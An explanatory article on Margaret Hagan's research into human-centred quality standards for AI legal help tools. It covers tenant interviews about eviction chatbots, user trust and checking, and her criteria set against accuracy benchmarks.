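# Margaret Hagan on human-centred standards for legal help AI

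## The article and the problem it addresses

Margaret Hagan, who directs the Legal Design Lab at Stanford University, argues in *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI* (2024) that the companies and policymakers who shape AI tools for legal problems should listen to the people who have those problems. Otherwise, she warns, they will hear only the claims that lawyers, court officials, advocates and regulators make about what the public needs. For the article, she asked members of the public, whom she calls community members, in interviews whether, how and why they would use a tool built on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to deal with a problem such as an eviction notice. The article appeared online on 26 February 2024 and in the 15 April 2024 issue (volume 382, issue 2270) of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, a journal of mathematics,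 physics and engineering.

"Legal help AI" covers any AI tool that the public uses to understand or deal with a legal problem, whether a general chatbot or a specialised product. A human-centred standard is a test of such a tool's quality that researchers develop with its users, starting from what those users need and what happens to them.

### The justice gap

Hagan's subject is part of what American lawyers call access to justice, which is people's ability to get help with their legal problems, and a fair resolution of them, whether or not they can pay a lawyer. In the United States, a person accused of a crime gets a lawyer even if they cannot afford one. The Legal Services Corporation (2022) points out that there is generally no such right in civil matters, which include evictions, debt claims and divorces, even when someone could lose their home. The corporation is an independent nonprofit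 that Congress established in 1974. It funds 129 legal aid organisations across the country, according to its release *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap* (2022).

The usual measure of the problem comes from the corporation's *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022), for which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed more than 5,000 adults. Low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had substantially affected them. Low-income households are those with incomes below 125% of the poverty threshold, and about 50 million people live in them. Three in four of these households had at least one civil legal problem in the previous year, and one in five had ten or more.

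Respondents sought legal help for only a quarter of their substantial problems. If nobody got enough help without looking for it, roughly four-fifths of the 92% are problems for which people never sought legal help, rather than problems that legal aid offices turned away. Nearly half of the people who hadn't sought help for a problem gave cost as a reason. Legal aid offices could hardly have helped them all, since the organisations that the Legal Services Corporation funds already turn away 49% of the eligible requests they get.

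Hagan and Groff (2024), in *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap*, note that the figure was 86% five years earlier. The corporation revised its survey between the two studies, so the change in method may account for some of the rise. Stanford University (2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of the 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year have at least one party without a lawyer. The consequences of not having a lawyer are starkest in eviction and debt cases.

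An eviction notice is a typical case. Housing is among the four most common kinds of civil problem in the justice gap survey, and the tenant could lose their home. The notice also starts a process with deadlines, and the tenant has to work out what it means, how long they have to respond, which form to use and who might help. A lawyer could answer most of these questions in minutes. A chatbot appears able to do the same, at little or no cost and on the same evening. But if it gives a wrong date, the tenant may lose the case without ever presenting a defence, and they have no easy way to tell that the date is wrong.

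### From court workshops to chatbots

Hagan received her law degree from Stanford in 2013, according to her speaker's page on Sched, a conference site, and founded the Legal Design Lab at about the same time. She now teaches at the law school and at the university's design institute. In *Stanford Prof On Using Legal AI To Help Real People* (Poggio, 2024), an interview with the legal news service Law360, she said that the lab's staff and students interview litigants, advocates and others to find where people get stuck, then try out remedies such as a rewritten summons, a text-message service or a change in a court's rules. They have spent several years on landlord-tenant disputes, with partners including the Los Angeles Superior Court and the National Center for State Courts.

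The method behind this is participatory design, in which a system's future users help decide what is wrong with it and what should replace it. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s as an approach to workplace decisions, and software developers later adopted it. In *Participatory Design for Innovation in Access to Justice*, Hagan (2019) argued for using it in courts. She wrote that lawyers had designed most of the technology meant for people without lawyers, and that the public had largely ignored it. One of her examples is an Arizona project that set up legal information kiosks with satellite links for Navajo and Hopi communities, who did not use them.

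The same essay describes an experiment that closely anticipates the 2024 article. In Santa Clara County, California, members of the lab approached people waiting in the courthouse and asked them to imagine that a civic foundation had hired them to spend its budget on making courts easier for people without lawyers. Each participant got ten cards, each with one idea, and a grid with four funding levels: $100,000, $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. No level could hold more than four cards, so participants could not simply approve of everything. They could add their own ideas on blank cards and had to explain their choices.

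Participants most liked the idea of a personalised chat, by phone or website, with lawyers, librarians or court staff. Virtual court hearings came second. Kiosks, workstations and paper explanations of the court process were the least popular. Participants wanted what Hagan calls "a face-to-face feeling", but did not need to meet in person, which for many meant time off work, childcare and parking.

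This evidence is only suggestive. The sessions lasted twenty minutes, Hagan does not give the total number of participants, and all of them had already reached a courthouse, which many people with legal problems never do. Still, the intended users of kiosks ranked them last, even though the legal profession had been paying for them.

The essay also suggests why professionals and the public might differ over legal help tools. US states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, meaning legal advice from anyone without a licence, and courts must stay neutral between the parties. Designers of these tools therefore avoided tailoring information to a particular person's case, although the Santa Clara participants asked for guidance tailored to theirs.

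In the years between, Hagan studied the places where people took their legal questions. *A Human-Centered Design Approach to Access to Justice* (Hagan, 2018) identified seven areas in which courts could become easier to use. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Scholarly Publications*, a list of her work, also includes a 2016 article on the internet as a legal help service and audits of search engines from 2020 and 2023. Chatbots were the next step, but she could not assume that the Santa Clara result applied to them, because those participants had asked for a conversation with a person. Whether people would want or trust a conversation with a language model was a new question, which the lab began putting to members of the public in June 2023.

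### The argument

Set out in steps, the article's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Policy on legal help AI draws on what legal experts assert about the public interest.
2. Those assertions may differ from what people with legal problems actually want and fear.
3. Researchers can ask the people themselves.
4. So the people's answers should counterbalance the experts' proposals.

The argument is persuasive when an expert is making a prediction about other people. A legal aid lawyer who says that tenants would never trust a chatbot, or that they need a simple screen with few choices, is making such a prediction, and a few dozen interviews with tenants can show it to be wrong. The lawyer may know a great deal about tenants from long practice, but that doesn't make the lawyer an authority on what tenants prefer.

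Asking users is a less reliable way to find out whether an answer is correct. A tenant can say that a reply was clear and reassuring without knowing that it cited another state's law. People may also want things that harm them, such as a confident prediction that no honest adviser would make about their case. Hagan does not propose to settle such matters by a vote of users. She told Poggio that the lab would test its own AI projects against the quality standards that experts consider necessary for safety, and her article uses the word "counterbalance", which implies that experts' views still count.

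The verb does not settle how much weight each side should have when they conflict, as they do over personal advice. A regulator who fears bad advice and wants to limit chatbots to general information cannot be satisfied along with a tenant who wants to know what to do about a notice by Friday. Interviews can show the regulator how the restriction harms the tenant, but not how often the advice would have been wrong. To find that out, someone who knows the law has to check the answers.

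Hagan means the "towards" in her title literally. In her abstract she promises "directions" that can offset the experts' proposals, not a finished code that a company could certify itself against or a regulator could enforce. Her list of criteria for a good or bad answer appears in two other papers, a workshop paper from December 2023 and a longer study from 2025.

### An interview study among network models

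Hagan's article reports interviews about eviction, but it appeared in a journal of mathematics and physics, as part of a theme issue on law as a complex system. The editors, Vivo, Katz and Ruhl (2024), introduced the issue in *A complexity science approach to law and governance*. They take it as given that legal systems are complex adaptive systems, that is, large networks of parts, without central control, in which simple rules give rise to complicated collective behaviour that changes through learning or evolution. A forest is a complex adaptive system, whereas a combustion engine is merely complicated and a hurricane is complex but does not adapt.

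Most of the other contributors worked with equations or large datasets. One team modelled the votes of US Supreme Court judges much as physicists model magnets, and another measured how the municipal codes of 3,259 cities grow with population. The editors placed Hagan's article in a group on legal practice and context, near two papers that tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on tax law and on the bar exam. The editors do not explain how her interviews relate to complexity. One plausible link is that people who answer court papers, or fail to, are as much a part of the legal system as judges are, so a tool that changes how millions of them behave will also change the courts.

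Vivo and colleagues report that Hagan also reviews the literature on how AI can help or undermine people's access to the civil courts. They caution that her results are "likely not generalizable to all circumstances", but say the results suggest research that others should pursue. That is a fair description of what a small set of interviews can do, and it fits her modest title.

### How common such use is now

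When Hagan began her interviews in 2023, it was unclear whether people without lawyers would use AI at all. In November 2026, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab published a study that nearly answers this question. They looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), they found such signs in more than a third of the civil suits filed in 2026 in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. In Santa Clara, the share was near zero in 2022.

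Detecting AI text in legal documents is difficult because lawyers repeat stock phrases and use a narrow vocabulary. In their summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the researchers report that a single detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To find a defensible setting, they needed documents they knew involved AI, which they found in a database of filings in which judges had caught invented citations. They then estimated what share of new complaints were more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. They call these estimates conservative.

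The rise was steepest among people who represent themselves. *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (Focal News, 2026) reports that in Santa Clara County, 19% of their complaints showed signs of AI in 2024 and 72% did in 2026. The share for lawyers' complaints was about a third. The increase in federal courts was smaller. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring federal civil suits without a lawyer, used a cruder measure based on sentence length and vocabulary. It reports a net increase of 9.8% in complaints that look AI-drafted, or 13.9% among those not written on a standard form.

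None of these figures covers Hagan's tenant directly, because they count complaints, and in an eviction case the landlord files the complaint. They also miss anyone who asks a chatbot what a notice means and then moves out or calls a legal aid office. But the studies do show that people without lawyers now use AI for a harder and riskier task than the one Hagan asked about, so a great many probably also use it for the easier one.

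Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the Bay Area study, told Focal News that AI could improve the complaints of people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but that it can also produce unreliable arguments, even when every case it cites is real. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at HAI who was not involved in the study, added that a count of AI-drafted documents does not measure how good they are or whether the people who file them win.

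## How people were interviewed and what they wanted

For her article, Hagan asked community members why they turned to a chatbot and what they hoped to get from it, which can't be learned by counting AI-drafted complaints. In structured interviews, they answered a set list of questions about problems such as an eviction notice. In design sessions, they looked at possible versions of an AI legal help tool, some simple and some complex, and described how they would want to use it. She also asked what risks concerned them and what value they saw in different kinds of tool.

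The simplest legal chatbot is an empty text box, and a tenant has to know what to type. A more complex version might ask which state the tenant lives in, suggest follow-up questions or display its sources, which gives a frightened person more help but also more to read. In her abstract, Hagan does not report which design people preferred or how many took part.

She described the interviews in general terms to Poggio in May 2024. She said many people were excited about using AI for legal problems and would probably do so, though interest was "not universal". Most people ask about rules, deadlines and their rights, and few do the kind of legal research that a corporate lawyer does. She added that people "really want" a plan of action, with steps to take, forms to use and services to contact. Members of the public told the lab much the same thing. Without that support, her remark could be the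 sort of claim about the public that her article warns against, because it came in an answer about quality criteria, for which the lab had been interviewing professionals.

The detailed figures below come from a companion study by students in the lab's course AI for Legal Help, which the Stanford Legal Design Lab (2024) published in January, before Hagan's article appeared. The study draws on 43 interviews, about half over Zoom and half in person at the Santa Clara County Family Courthouse. The lab says the students did this research between September and December 2023 and presented it that December to guests from technology companies, state bars and legal aid groups. Some of the same people may appear in Hagan's article, since the lab had been running such interviews since June.

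### One session from start to finish

Each participant met two or three interviewers for 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewers worked through an online form, and participants answered most questions by moving a slider from 0 to 6. Each participant received a $40 gift card, which they could keep even if they stopped early.

The interviewers first asked participants how confident they were that they could resolve a legal issue, how often they looked online for answers to their problems, and whether they had ever used an AI tool like ChatGPT. They also asked participants to think about an issue with a landlord or a lender, to get them into the right frame of mind, and to rate how much they would trust information from an AI tool about a legal problem.

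Then the interviewers introduced the fictional problem, in which the participant comes home to their apartment and finds an eviction notice. Participants could ask ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat about it (the last two are now called Gemini and Copilot). Zoom participants shared their screens. People at the courthouse could type for themselves or tell an interviewer what to type. Anyone who did not want to open an account could use Bing Chat, which did not require one, or borrow a student's login. A few people at the courthouse began typing details of their own cases, and the interviewers steered them back to the fictional problem to protect their privacy.

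Afterwards the participants rated their trust again, said how helpful the tool had been, chose their next steps and scored a list of possible improvements. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative*, this design was meant to compare how helpful and trustworthy people imagine AI to be with how they find it in use. The same before-and-after questions appear in the Lab's *User interviews on AI & Access to Justice*, which covers interviews up to early 2024. The Lab's *User Research on AI for Access to Justice* lists further questions about format, such as whether people prefer short or long answers and text or visuals.

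### What people asked for

The participants scored the proposed features from 0, not helpful at all, to 6, extremely helpful.

| Proposed feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
| List of websites with more information | 5.3 |
| Location picker, to tell the tool where the user is | 4.8 |
| Checkmark on information that experts have approved | 4.3 |
| Warning labels | 3.9 |
| Government logo beside information from official websites | 3.4 |

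The location picker would be useful because eviction rules differ from state to state and often from city to city, and most participants did not volunteer their location. The checkmark would take more work. The students imagined that legal experts would review common answers in advance, and the mark would appear when a chatbot's reply matched one they had approved. The low score for the government logo is surprising, since a lawyer would probably trust an official source above most others. Perhaps people facing eviction don't find the government reassuring, or they wanted a feature they could click on.

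Participants could pick more than one of four next steps: calling or writing to someone, using a search engine, speaking to the landlord, or continuing the chat. All groups most often chose to call or write to someone. Continuing the chat was the least popular choice except among people with moderate experience of AI. The students suggest that the tool may have failed to help or may already have given people all they needed. People may also have seen the chatbot as preparation for talking to a person, which would fit the Santa Clara card exercise, where the favourite idea was a chat with a lawyer, librarian or court worker.

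Evidence from real disputes supports this last reading. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people across the UK, as summarised in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had used a chatbot for help. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, these 233 drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% of them relied on the chatbot alone. But chatbot users were less likely than non-users to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

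In their own words, the class's participants asked above all for clear next steps, but also for reassurance that they were on the right track. One would have welcomed a second opinion even from "a soon-to-be-evil robot". Another liked the question-and-answer site Quora because people there described the same problem in detail, including how it felt. Others asked for larger type, videos, or a voice to read the answer to people who don't read well.

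The main worries were privacy, accuracy and language. One participant didn't want to guess at what to type, because the tool was logging personal information and seemed to need more of it to give a useful answer. The details that would make an answer fit a tenant's case are often the ones the tenant has most reason to keep private. A Chinese-speaking participant said her husband often found translated information "not quite right". The class conducted three interviews in Spanish and one in Mandarin, too few to test how well the tools served people who speak little English.

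The transcripts that JUSTICE collected suggest uses that the eviction exercise was unlikely to bring out, because a person with a fictional notice has no half-written letter and no lawyer to check up on. Seventy-seven of the 233 chatbot users shared real conversations. Many had pasted in a draft letter and asked for a better one, or asked the chatbot to write a complaint. One wanted a telephone script for dealing with a bailiff, and another pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

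### Beginners and experienced users

The students sorted participants by their answer to the question about past use of AI. Those who answered 0 or 1 were beginners (about 40%), 2 to 4 intermediate (37%), and 5 or 6 experts (24%). In a sample of 43, that is roughly 17, 16 and 10 people. "Expert" here means someone who uses AI regularly, whether or not they know the law.

Participants entered 1.6 prompts on average, and beginners entered the most, about 1.8. The students found that beginners wrote broad prompts and experts specific ones. A beginner typed "renters rights", an intermediate user asked about their rights "in the state of Florida for eviction", and an expert asked for a list of helpful websites. These examples only partly support the pattern, because the intermediate user's question is the best of the three from a lawyer's point of view. It names both the state and the problem.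 The expert knew how to get something useful out of a chatbot, but not necessarily what matters in an eviction.

Satisfaction did not rise steadily with experience either. Experts rated the interaction 4.7 for helpfulness, beginners 4.3 and intermediate users 3.7. Perhaps intermediate users expected more than the tool gave them, but the groups were so small that a few low ratings could account for the dip.

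A deeper problem with the comparison is that beginners and experts differed in many ways besides experience. A survey company recruited the Zoom participants, who had all been landlords or tenants, and the students point out that people who sign up for online research are likely to be comfortable with technology. Interviewers approached the other participants in the courthouse lobby, where some had come on their own business and others to accompany a friend or relative. The Zoom group included more intermediate and expert users, and the courthouse group more beginners. Experts were also more likely to be white and male. Beginners may therefore have behaved differently because they were inexperienced, or because the lobby was noisy, they were worried about a pending case or a student was typing for them. People may be readier to ask a second question when dictating to an interviewer than when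 typing alone, which could explain why beginners entered more prompts.

### Trust and checking

Before trying the chatbot, participants rated their trust in it at 2.3 on average, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 6 (complete trust). Afterwards the average was 3.4, slightly above the midpoint. One expert explained a high rating by saying that the tool had listed websites they already knew. One beginner still gave a low rating because they had no way to confirm that the information was accurate.

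Participants acted less cautiously than they spoke. The Stanford Legal Design Lab students noticed that a handful of participants who expressed distrust still made approving comments as they read, and seemed to accept specific facts, such as the number of days an ordinance required, without question. A wrong number of days is the error most likely to make a tenant lose their home. Other participants said that the answers "sounded legit" or that "it's hard for AI to do wrong". No participant used Bard's button for running a web search next to its answer, which let users compare the two. Yet the same group gave its highest score to a list of websites to visit.

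The chatbots of 2023 gave them reason to check. The students saw the chatbots invent legal organisations, resources and court cases, and assume a user's race or gender. Sometimes the chatbots gave an incomplete list of rights or steps with no hint that anything was missing. Companies have replaced those models several times since, so the frequency of these errors is no guide to current tools. The participants' reactions are of more lasting interest. The students quote one reaction to an incomplete list: "Nothing was missing, that was everything I needed." Someone new to eviction law cannot see what a list leaves out, however often that happens.

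The rise in trust is hard to interpret because nobody compared participants who got a correct answer with participants who got a wrong one. If trust had risen after correct answers and fallen after wrong ones, that would have been a sign that participants were judging the quality of the answers. Without that comparison, the rise may only show that a fluent and polite answer is persuasive.

Experiments on legal advice make that plausible. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports three experiments, with 288 people in total, using advice from lawyers and from a language model. When participants did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the model's. When they did know, their willingness did not differ significantly. They could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The class's participants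 knew they were using AI, and their low trust at the start suggests that knowing this made them more wary. Many of them then seem to have been won over by reading the text itself.

Making answers easier to check may not stop people from relying on them too much. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people relied too much on a chatbot even though they could also search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. People who consulted a second AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. These findings raise doubts about the most popular feature in the class's study, a list of websites, because it helps only people who open the sites and can recognise the right information.

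Ignorance of chatbot errors doesn't seem to be the problem either. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, though 27% said this happened only rarely. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that checking may be a habit largely separate from trust, so people may check a chatbot they trust or fail to check one they distrust. If so, a trust slider is a poor measure of how safely people use these tools, and the unused button in Bard is better evidence.

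### How far the interviews can be trusted

Some of the class's numbers are more reliable than others. If individual ratings typically fell about 1.5 points from the average, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, an average from 43 people would have a margin of error of about half a point, and an average from ten experts about a full point. On that assumption, the list of websites was more popular than the government logo, and the rise in trust was more than chance. The order of the expert checkmark and the warning labels could easily change in another sample, and so could the ranking of the user groups by satisfaction.

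Most participants came from Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, where people may hear more about AI than they do elsewhere. A larger sample alone would not fix this. The students saw no clear link between age and familiarity with AI, but acknowledged that their sample might be too small to reveal one. In the JUSTICE survey, 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds with a recent legal problem had used a chatbot for it, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64.

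Using an eviction scenario may also overstate how willing the public is to use AI for legal help. In a survey by Seabrooke (2024), 45% of respondents said they were likely to ask a language model for legal advice in the future, but this ranged from 58% for tenancy law to 25% for civil disputes.

In 2022, another class at the Stanford Legal Design Lab interviewed sixteen tenants, landlords and "navigators", who help tenants through an eviction. Several tenants said that they might have been able to look for help for someone else, but that stress had made it hard to think clearly about their own case. One of them, Linda, worked helping people facing eviction, but she began to doubt what she knew about her own rights when she fell three days behind on rent and her landlord sent her a notice. Most of the tenants had never thought of their trouble as a legal matter and looked for money to pay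 the rent. Some never received a formal notice.

The eviction exercise skips these early difficulties. The participant has a notice, knows that the problem is legal, and has a chatbot open while two or three interviewers wait for them to use it. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) suggests that public-facing AI tools may help people recognise that a problem is legal, but the exercise cannot test this because participants are told so at the start.

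It is less clear which way the fiction distorts the findings on trust. People with nothing to lose have little reason to check a deadline, so the interviews may make the public look more careless than it is. JUSTICE's finding that real users consult several sources gives some support to this, but those users may not have checked the chatbot's answer against the other sources. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of people using AI for real legal problems. A minority described checking the advice, for example by putting the question to several models. Most didn't mention checking, though they may have done it.

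The students proposed following participants for months and watching people use the tools with no instructions beyond logging in. Either would be an improvement, but a few dozen supervised sessions are enough for some purposes. A designer who has watched people type "renters rights" and stop after one or two prompts has good reason to make the tool ask users which state they live in and what the notice says, even without knowing exactly what share of the public behaves this way.

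## How her quality criteria differ from accuracy scores

Most researchers judge a chatbot's answers to legal questions by an accuracy score, the share of answers that match a reference answer. Hagan's quality criteria instead list separate features that make an answer more or less useful to the person who asked, and only a few of these features concern correctness.

### What an accuracy score measures

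The bar exam and tax law papers in the same theme issue as Hagan's article both relied on accuracy scores. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 all three parts of the bar exam, which many US jurisdictions require people to pass before they can practise law. Vivo and colleagues report that GPT-4 passed comfortably with simple prompts, and that OpenAI helped to check that it had not seen the questions in training. It made some of the same mistakes as good students, for example on the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult property law rule. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* that other researchers have contested the bar exam study's methods and conclusions.

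Nay and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions on US tax law. They generated the facts and figures at random, so no model could have memorised the answers. They also varied how much legal text they supplied, from none to the exact provision that decided the case. The models reached high accuracy but fell short of an expert tax lawyer.

Hagan and 39 co-authors wrote LegalBench (2023), a collection of 162 tasks that test the accuracy of AI models. The tasks fall into six categories: spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule, applying a rule, predicting the outcome, interpreting a legal text and identifying the function of an argument. For example, a model asked where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements gets credit for answering Rule 4 and none for answering Rule 5.

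Current models do well on the leaderboard in *LegalBench* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI. As of the 13 October update, Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, while GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, had 80.46%. Fewer than two points separate the top ten, so the scores are little help to a tenant choosing among them.

Scores also depend on the form of the question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of 305 multiple-choice questions correctly. On 737 questions that required written answers, it scored 0.447 out of 1 on an automatic measure of correctness. The two figures are not directly comparable, because sound answers can score low on automatic measures if they differ from the reference answer. But a tenant needs a written answer, which is much harder to mark than a multiple-choice one.

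In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) object to the benchmark questions themselves. Someone with legal training has already put the facts in order and removed the irrelevant ones. People without lawyers bury important facts or leave them out, so Lou and Shin regard benchmark scores as an upper limit on how well a model will serve them. In a small demonstration, they added typos or irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 law exam questions and tested three small, older OpenAI models. Accuracy generally fell and the models' ranking changed, but the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

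### The 22 criteria and their ratings

Lou and Shin want more realistic questions, whereas Hagan wants a different way of marking the answers. She proposed one in her December 2023 workshop paper, *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help*. The paper covers a single task, the first reply to someone who describes a legal problem and asks for help. It appears in full in New York Courts' training materials, *AI and the Legal Profession* (2024).

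Hagan first asked an international network of professionals who help people without lawyers how they judged such replies. Several had no rubric. Others had lawyers read old chat transcripts and flag whatever looked wrong. So she drafted her own list, drawing on a legal technologist's survey and her earlier work on search engines. She kept each criterion narrow so that people without legal training, and possibly software, could apply it.

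In November 2023, Hagan went through the list with 21 legal experts, including legal aid lawyers, court specialists and a law librarian, in half-hour video interviews. She asked them to imagine advising the makers of a search engine or chatbot, and to rate each criterion from 0 to 6 by how likely it was to benefit users or protect them from harm. The table gives the average ratings, which she reports as whole numbers.

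| Category | Criteria, with average importance out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Not offensive or hateful (6); plain language (6); uncluttered layout (5); empathy (4) |
| Content coverage | Specific to the user's jurisdiction (5); clear steps (5); forms and tools (5); relevant laws, rights and obligations (4); referrals to services (4); citations to law (3) |
| Content quality | No misstatement of the law (6); no misstatement of forms (6); no misstatement of procedure (5); not too generic (5); comprehensive (3); understands the user's issues (no rating reported) |
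| Sources | Run by legal experts (5); nonprofit or government (4); local (4) |
| Warnings | May contain mistakes (4); speak to a lawyer first (3) |
| Equity | Not biased (5) |

The categories require reviewers with different expertise. Someone with modest training can check whether an answer contains a form or a phone number, but only someone who knows the law can tell whether the form is the right one. The source criteria measure quality indirectly, on the assumption that a local legal aid office is more likely to be right than a commercial website.

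Citations, comprehensiveness and advice to see a lawyer received the three lowest ratings, though lawyers tend to associate them with careful work. One expert said covering every detail can harm the reader. Another said ordinary users "don't care about the source, they care about the answer". A court policy expert thought disclaimers could leave people too frightened to act.

Most of the experts considered accuracy essential, but a few thought people worry about it too much. One pointed out that rules change constantly and that individual courtrooms have unwritten ones, so even official websites contain errors. This expert would accept small mistakes if the answer told people to check with their local court.

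These ratings are all professional opinions, so they have the weakness Hagan warns about in her 2024 article. But they show that professionals who work with the public don't simply want a chatbot to write like a lawyer.

Five of the experts also wanted the tool to ask questions, because people often don't know which details matter. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* now lists 24 criteria. It has added this one, which it calls elicitation, and empowerment, which means using language that encourages a person to deal with the problem rather than avoid it. The list does not include access regardless of language or disability, which three experts had proposed as a criterion.

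### What users added

Hagan brought users into the research with a later paper, *Measuring What Matters*, which she wrote for the JURIX 2024 conference on legal information systems and posted on the research site SSRN in 2025. It describes a three-part study. Forty-six community members tested AI legal help tools and commented on how useful and trustworthy they were. Twenty-one legal professionals ranked the quality criteria (the number matches the 2023 paper, so they may be the same people). Legal experts then assessed real AI answers to find common faults.

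She draws four main criteria from this work. Accuracy means correct legal information, with enough context when using a right is risky. Actionability means concrete steps the person can take. Empowerment means helping people feel able to handle the problem. Strategic caution means avoiding needless fear that stops people from acting.

Hagan's best example of a risky right is withholding rent. In many states, tenants can legally do this if the landlord fails to make necessary repairs. But the landlord may respond by filing for eviction, and tenants often lose if they have not followed strict procedures. An answer that only states the right is correct, but a tenant who relies on it could lose their home. Hagan would have the chatbot also describe the risk and name a tenants' organisation to contact first. Both answers would probably get full marks on a test of legal knowledge.

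This is consistent with her criticism of disclaimers, because a warning about withholding rent tells the tenant what could go wrong and whom to call, whereas "consult a lawyer" is of little use to someone who can't afford one. Both users and experts gave citations low priority, though Hagan sees some value in them for checking an answer or showing a landlord that the tenant knows the law. The students' participants did want a list of websites, so people may welcome sources they can use even if they don't want statutes.

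### An illustration: one eviction notice, two answers

The state, the tenant and both answers in this example are invented. Suppose the state gives tenants five court days (days when the court is open) to file a written response to eviction papers from a court. A tenant tells a chatbot that an eviction notice arrived that day with court papers, and asks what to do.

Answer A explains that a landlord cannot remove a tenant without a court order and that the tenant has five court days to respond. It cites the statute and recommends consulting a lawyer. Answer B tells the tenant to file a form called an answer, usually within about a week, and to call the court clerk today to confirm the deadline. It links to the form, gives the local legal aid office's phone number and asks which county the tenant lives in.

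A scores higher on correctness alone because it matches the reference answer of five court days. B's "about a week" does not match it, although in an ordinary week both give the same date.

Answer B is better by Hagan's criteria. It includes clear steps, the form, a referral and a question about location. Its deadline is imprecise, but the tenant learns how to get the exact date. Answer A meets the criteria for citations and for advice to see a lawyer, which the experts considered among the least important. A tenant who reads it learns that they must respond but not how to do so.

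The best answer would combine B's steps with A's deadline. The choice between precision and actionability arises only when the chatbot doesn't have the exact rule, perhaps because the tenant has not said where they live.

### When the deadline is wrong

Suppose that Answer B gives the deadline as 14 days and leaves out the call to the clerk. It still has the form, the steps and the phone number, but a tenant who trusts it may lose the case by default. Hagan argues that a "slightly less precise but highly actionable" answer can be better than a correct one that the person can't act on. Yet the same study found that the most harmful errors were about procedure, such as filing deadlines and court names, and that partly true answers did more damage than completely wrong ones because people believed them.

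The two findings are compatible if "less precise" does not mean "wrong". Hagan's own example of a good answer is vague but honest, saying that the deadline is often 7 days but may differ, and linking to local forms. Her slogan that actionability matters more than accuracy goes too far, because clear steps make a wrong deadline more dangerous. The 2023 ratings don't support it either, since the experts rated correct law and forms 6 and clear steps 5.

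A scoring system can't simply add up the criteria. If the experts' ratings were used as points, which Hagan does not propose in the 2023 paper, the 21 rated criteria would total 97 points. An answer that misstated the deadline but met every other criterion could lose the tenant their home, yet it would score 92, or 95%. An answer with no errors but no steps, forms or referrals would score 83, or 86%.

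A better system would first reject any answer with an error that could make someone lose their case, then compare the rest on clarity and usefulness. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant (2026)* similarly proposes that tests of self-help tools should check whether the tools prevent foreseeable mistakes, such as missing a deadline or filing in the wrong court.

The scoring rule can change the result greatly. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 90.58% with partial credit for incomplete answers, but 55.29% when answers had to meet every requirement. Failing an answer for any fault would be too strict for legal help, since a missing citation rarely hurts a tenant. The direction of an error also matters, because a tenant who thinks a deadline is two days earlier than it is will usually be fine.

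In a post for the Stanford Legal Design Lab, Hagan separates errors from harms, a distinction she takes from research on medical safety. She imagines a chatbot wrongly telling a tenant that tenants have 60 days to pay overdue rent before a landlord can sue. The tenant sends this claim to the landlord, who gives in, and the tenant suffers no harm. But another tenant could rely on the same answer and lose their home. A reviewer who sees only the text has to estimate how likely an error is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

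### How current models handle lay people's questions

Escher and colleagues turned 65 court cases about people who got legal help from non-lawyers into three-message conversations. They used these to test 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. About 58% of the replies contained what the courts in those cases had treated as legal advice, and newer models gave it more often. The models recommended outside help in 81% of replies, but less often after the first message. Hagan's criteria would not capture that decline because they cover only the first reply.

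An answer that tells a person which form to file may count as unauthorised practice, but it also earns credit for actionability. A high rate of legal advice therefore does not show that the answers are bad. Hagan argues that tests based on unauthorised practice do not necessarily reflect what benefits consumers.

Lawyers' opinions of the advice are more relevant to her argument. Four attorneys each read ten of the conversations, on immigration, foreclosure or personal injury. They found false or incomplete statements, but also failures that an accuracy score would not detect. For example, chatbots did not ask people injured in car accidents about neurological symptoms. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested ways to halt it, such as bankruptcy, without finding out whether a delay would help them.

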